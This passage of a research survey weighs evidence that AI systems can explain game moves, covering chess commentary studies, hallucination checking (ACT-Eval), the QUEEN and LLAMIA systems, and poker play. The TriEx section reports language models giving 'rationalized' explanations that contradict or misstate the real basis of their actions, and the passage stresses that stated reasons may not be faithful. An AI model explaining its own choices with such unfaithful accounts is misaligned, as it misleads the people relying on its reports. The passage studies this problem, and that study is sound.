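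There is less evidence that such material can be turned into good explanations. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) points out that high-level concepts are easier to interpret but lack detail about the actual moves. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* notes that researchers have already passed engine concepts to language models to generate commentary. Press and Golubev tested one such system, which uses probes of Leela's network. It scored 5.1% on their measure, only two points more than the same language model without the probes.

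## Testing explanations written by language models

Language models can write the readable prose that game engines lack, and researchers have used them in three ways. A language model can explain a move that a separate engine chose. Researchers can also join a language model to a chess network, making a single system that picks moves and explains them. Finally, a general-purpose language model can play the game itself and explain its own moves.

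### Putting an engine's move into words

In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024), Kim, Goh and colleagues combined concept probing with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. They trained probes on Leela's network for 21 concepts from Stockfish 8.

In one example, Black moves the queen to the square d3. The system scores each concept before and after the move to find the ones it affects most, which here are pawns, Black's passed pawns (those with no enemy pawn in their way) and the safety of White's king. GPT-4o receives these concepts, the engine's evaluation and a list of the attacks on enemy pieces. It then writes that the move is strong because it supports the advance of the passed pawn on c3 and keeps up the pressure on White. When GPT-4o receives only the engine's evaluation, it wrongly writes that the queen is threatening to take a rook.

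A layperson who knows the rules could probably follow the final sentence. But it gives a rationale for the move rather than an engine's reason for choosing it, because the concept scores measure only how the position changed. The test moves also came from annotated games on an online forum, not from an engine's own play.

Five players, all rated above 1500 on the website Chess.com, judged comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, correctness rose from 0.36 for GPT-4o alone to 0.60 with the engine and concepts, close to the 0.62 for comments by forum users. GPT-4o with the engine and concepts scored 0.59 for completeness, compared with 0.30 for the forum comments, which were about half as long. Kim and colleagues note that commentary is often meant for beginners, but they did not test the comments on any.

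*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* describes a test that did include weak players. Stockfish supplies the best move in a puzzle, up to three strong replies by the opponent and the best answer to each. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, turns these moves into a short description of the strategy.

The researchers judged a description by how well someone could play with its help. At each of the opponent's turns, they tried up to three replies and continued with the one the player handled worst. The score was the player's estimated chance of winning from the final position. Thirty university students each attempted 30 puzzles from a children's chess book, ten with no description, ten with the book's solution and ten with o3's description. Perfect play would score 0.722.

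| Players | Replies tried | No description | Book's solution | o3's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | One | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 |
| All 30 | Up to three | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 |
| Rated 800 or below | One | 0.415 | 0.528 | 0.556 |
| Rated 800 or below | Up to three | 0.396 | 0.494 | 0.453 |

Both kinds of description helped even players who were close to laypeople. The book's solutions seem to remain more useful when the opponent leaves the expected line, though the gap is small compared with the differences between players. The book's were also typically much shorter. For one puzzle, the book explains in a single sentence that White gives up the queen and then wins it back with a knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once. The o3 version goes through the opponent's possible replies one by one and calls a black knight a pawn, which could easily confuse a beginner.

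Concepts alone helped little with choosing moves. When o3 played the puzzles in a separate test, its score rose from 0.622 to 0.813 with descriptions based on the tree, but only to 0.648 with descriptions based on concepts such as "fork". However, people can follow a strategy without understanding it, and the researchers didn't ask the students whether the descriptions felt concise or complete, so the study supports the lenient reading only indirectly.

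### How much of the commentary is true

The middle reading also requires factual accuracy, which *Hallucinations on the Board* measures with a method called ACT-Eval. A language model splits a commentary into single claims, and each claim into parts that a program can check. Another language model then chooses from more than 15 chess tools, which can look up the piece on a square, list legal moves, play out a variation or get an evaluation from Stockfish. A claim counts as correct only if all its parts are correct.

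According to one fluent explanation, moving the queen to e4 centralises it, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares an invasion along the e-file. The first claim is true, but the queen does not attack b4 from e4, and a pawn blocks the e-file.

The researchers asked six language models to explain 325 moves to an intermediate player. Four of them did so both with and without the chess tools.

| Model | False parts, no tools | False parts, with tools | Fully correct claims, with tools | Expert points covered, with tools |
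|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 74.1% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 59.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 56.4% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | – | – | – |

Even the best model made errors in about a quarter of its claims. If errors were independent, an explanation with three claims would be entirely correct only 41% of the time. Errors probably cluster, though, which would make the share of entirely correct explanations higher.

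The true error rates may be higher than the table suggests. Four strong amateurs checked 50 claims and agreed with 83–94% of ACT-Eval's "incorrect" verdicts but with only 14–57% of its "correct" ones, partly because the comparison treated "mostly correct" as incorrect. GPT-5.4 judged the commentaries for the table. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged a subset of them, the models kept the same order but their error rates changed.

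For the 125 moves with notes by human experts, the last column of the table shows the share of the experts' points that each commentary included. Tools made GPT-5.4 more accurate but did not help it find more of these points; without tools, it covered 44.6% of them. An explanation can therefore be true and still miss the reason for a move. In one position, Black's queen gives check and forces White's king to a square where a rook sacrifice wins White's queen. A sample commentary makes defensible statements about Black's attack but never mentions the sacrifice, and a layperson might well think the commentary is complete.

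Language models can miss such faults too. Kim and colleagues had proposed an automatic judge that uses engine analysis to score a commentary out of five. The ACT-Eval researchers tried this judge on 264 commentaries in which at least half the checkable parts were false. It rated 40% of them highly for relevance and 25% highly for completeness. A reader who cannot check the commentary against the board would probably not do much better.

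The tested models' commentary on an engine's moves was not yet reliable enough to satisfy the middle reading of the forecast. It does not satisfy the strict reading either, because there is no evidence that it is faithful.

### Systems that play and explain

QUEEN, the system in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connects Leela's network to a small language model through extra layers, which give the language model access to Leela's internal activity while it writes. The researchers first trained these layers on questions whose answers a program could check, such as which pieces stand on a file or which moves would be legal after a given sequence. They then used several thousand examples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol to teach the system the form of an explanation.

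The researchers improved the explanations with a written version of search. QUEEN names three promising moves and analyses the position after each one. Another language model combines the three analyses into an explanation of why one move is best, and QUEEN trains on the result. Over seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating on the scale used by the chess site Lichess rose from 1782 to 2697. The median grandmaster is rated 2730. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2201, and GPT-5.6-Sol, which is newer than any model in the ACT-Eval table, scored 2071. Each estimate is based on only 32 games.

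QUEEN's explanations improved less than its play. GPT-5.6-Sol judged them on three qualities, each scored out of five. QUEEN scored 4.45 for fluency and 3.51 for considering the relevant variations, the same score GPT-5.6-Sol gave its own explanations. For using chess ideas correctly and avoiding invented facts, QUEEN scored only 2.76, while GPT-5.6-Sol gave itself 3.61. The researchers suspect that false ideas carry over from one round of training to the next. The scores come from the same kind of judge that ACT-Eval showed was unreliable, and they can't be converted into error rates.

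QUEEN's analyses aren't short either. They cover 30 individual moves on average, counting both sides, which few laypeople would call concise.

*Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with LLAMIA. A small network converts Leela's internal activity into 32 inputs that a language model can process alongside words. The model can also get Leela's activity for the position that would follow a hypothetical move. For comparison, the researchers trained a second version that received only text, such as Leela's top moves and their scores.

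Twelve players rated at least 1700 compared the commentaries and preferred LLAMIA's in 72% of 180 judgments. Its lead was larger for insight (1.7 points) than for accuracy (1.1). This is better evidence than scores from a language model, but these players were far from laypeople. The paper's automatic scores need some caution because two of its tables give different averages (45.8 and 50.3) for LLAMIA on the same explanation task. The paper mainly reports how often LLAMIA matches human players' moves (53%) and solves puzzles (91.5%), so LLAMIA's playing strength is hard to compare with QUEEN's.

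These designs could in principle meet the strict reading in chess, since the same network produces both the move and the words, but the evidence that they do is indirect. When several moves were almost equally good, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 54% of the time, so it is not simply copying Leela's move and explaining it afterwards. LLAMIA's results got worse when Harini and colleagues replaced some of the inputs from Leela with inputs from unrelated positions, which suggests that Leela's activity contributes useful information. Neither result shows that the reasons in a particular explanation led to the move. It is also unclear whether the designs meet the lenient reading, because no laypeople rated the explanations. QUEEN's low mark for using chess ideas correctly counts against it on the middle reading.

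### General language models explaining their own play

*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied six language models from 2025 as they played poker. Before each action, a model wrote down its reasons. It also kept numerical profiles of its opponents' traits, such as aggressiveness, and received an estimate of its chance of winning the hand.

Language models acting as auditors compared the stated reasons with the action and the facts of the game. They classed 43% of explanations as "rationalized", meaning they contained contradictions, gave implausible reasons or left out something important. The share was 31% before any shared cards appeared and 61–65% afterwards, when decisions became more complex. A simpler check based on fixed rules flagged 21% overall. Across the six models tested, the share that the auditors classed as rationalized ranged from 29% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 55% for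 GPT-4.1-mini.

Wang and colleagues call explanations that pass this audit "faithful", but the audit tests whether they are consistent, not whether they describe what caused the decision. If a model misreads its odds and its explanation repeats the error, the explanation is wrong about the game but may still correctly describe why the model made its decision.

A second experiment comes closer to testing causes. The researchers changed one number in a model's profile of an opponent, left the rest of the prompt alone and had the model decide again. Its action changed in about a quarter of cases, and nearly 90% of those changes were in the expected direction. The profiles therefore influence play, and a model that cites an opponent's aggressiveness may be giving a real reason. The experiment does not show whether the reasons a model writes in a given hand are the ones that affected its decision.

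These results count against the 2025 models on both the middle and strict readings, though newer models may do better. They provide little evidence about the lenient reading, because no laypeople judged the explanations. The milestone also concerns games that machines play well, and general language models still play chess much worse than the best engines. Even an accurate explanation of a language model's own weaker move would not explain the engine's choice.

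### Evidence from other games

Poker is the only game besides chess in which these studies examined explanations of individual moves. The strategy descriptions also helped o3 play xiangqi (Chinese chess), closing about 54% of the gap between its unaided score and perfect play, compared with 75% in chess. The researchers chose xiangqi because less is written about it online in English, which probably leaves language models with less knowledge of it. Harini and colleagues adapted LLAMIA to Go, but they tested how well it predicted human moves, not whether it could explain them.

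None of these systems explains play in a real-time video game. The StarCraft II explanations that Madumal and colleagues tested in 2019 covered a simplified version of the game and were not written by a language model. The evidence is too limited to show whether machines can explain such games to laypeople.

### Could a leading lab build this within a year?

The survey asked what a well-resourced lab could do in under a year, and much of the work so far has needed far less than that. QUEEN has about four billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and generating its initial explanations with GPT-5.6-Sol cost $652. When the researchers replaced these with explanations built from templates and Stockfish's analysis, the system's play improved just as well over the first few rounds. A lab could apply the same method to a much stronger language model.

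The system could also use a checker like ACT-Eval to remove false claims before anyone reads them. In a sample of 29 errors that all four human reviewers had identified with high confidence, ACT-Eval missed 21%, while the same model without chess tools missed 48%. But a layperson needs only one or two good reasons for a move, so the system could drop any claim it could not confirm. For other games, a lab that has trained a strong player will usually also have a simulator of the game, which it could use to build similar tools.

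The main doubt about this plan is whether the system would choose the right reasons. Checking removes false statements but doesn't identify which true ones matter, and even the best model in the ACT-Eval study missed about 40% of the experts' points. Judging what will satisfy a beginner is another problem, and there is almost no direct evidence on it. Chess is also an unusually favourable case because it has a huge stock of annotated games, free engines and ready-made software for checking moves. In a real-time game, someone would first have to decide which of thousands of small actions need explaining and what a correct explanation would look like.

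These obstacles look manageable if a lab only has to satisfy laypeople in familiar board games, but harder to overcome if nearly every statement must be true. Faithfulness is a different kind of problem. Chess tools can show that a statement about the board is false, but they can't show whether a true statement had anything to do with why the machine chose its move.
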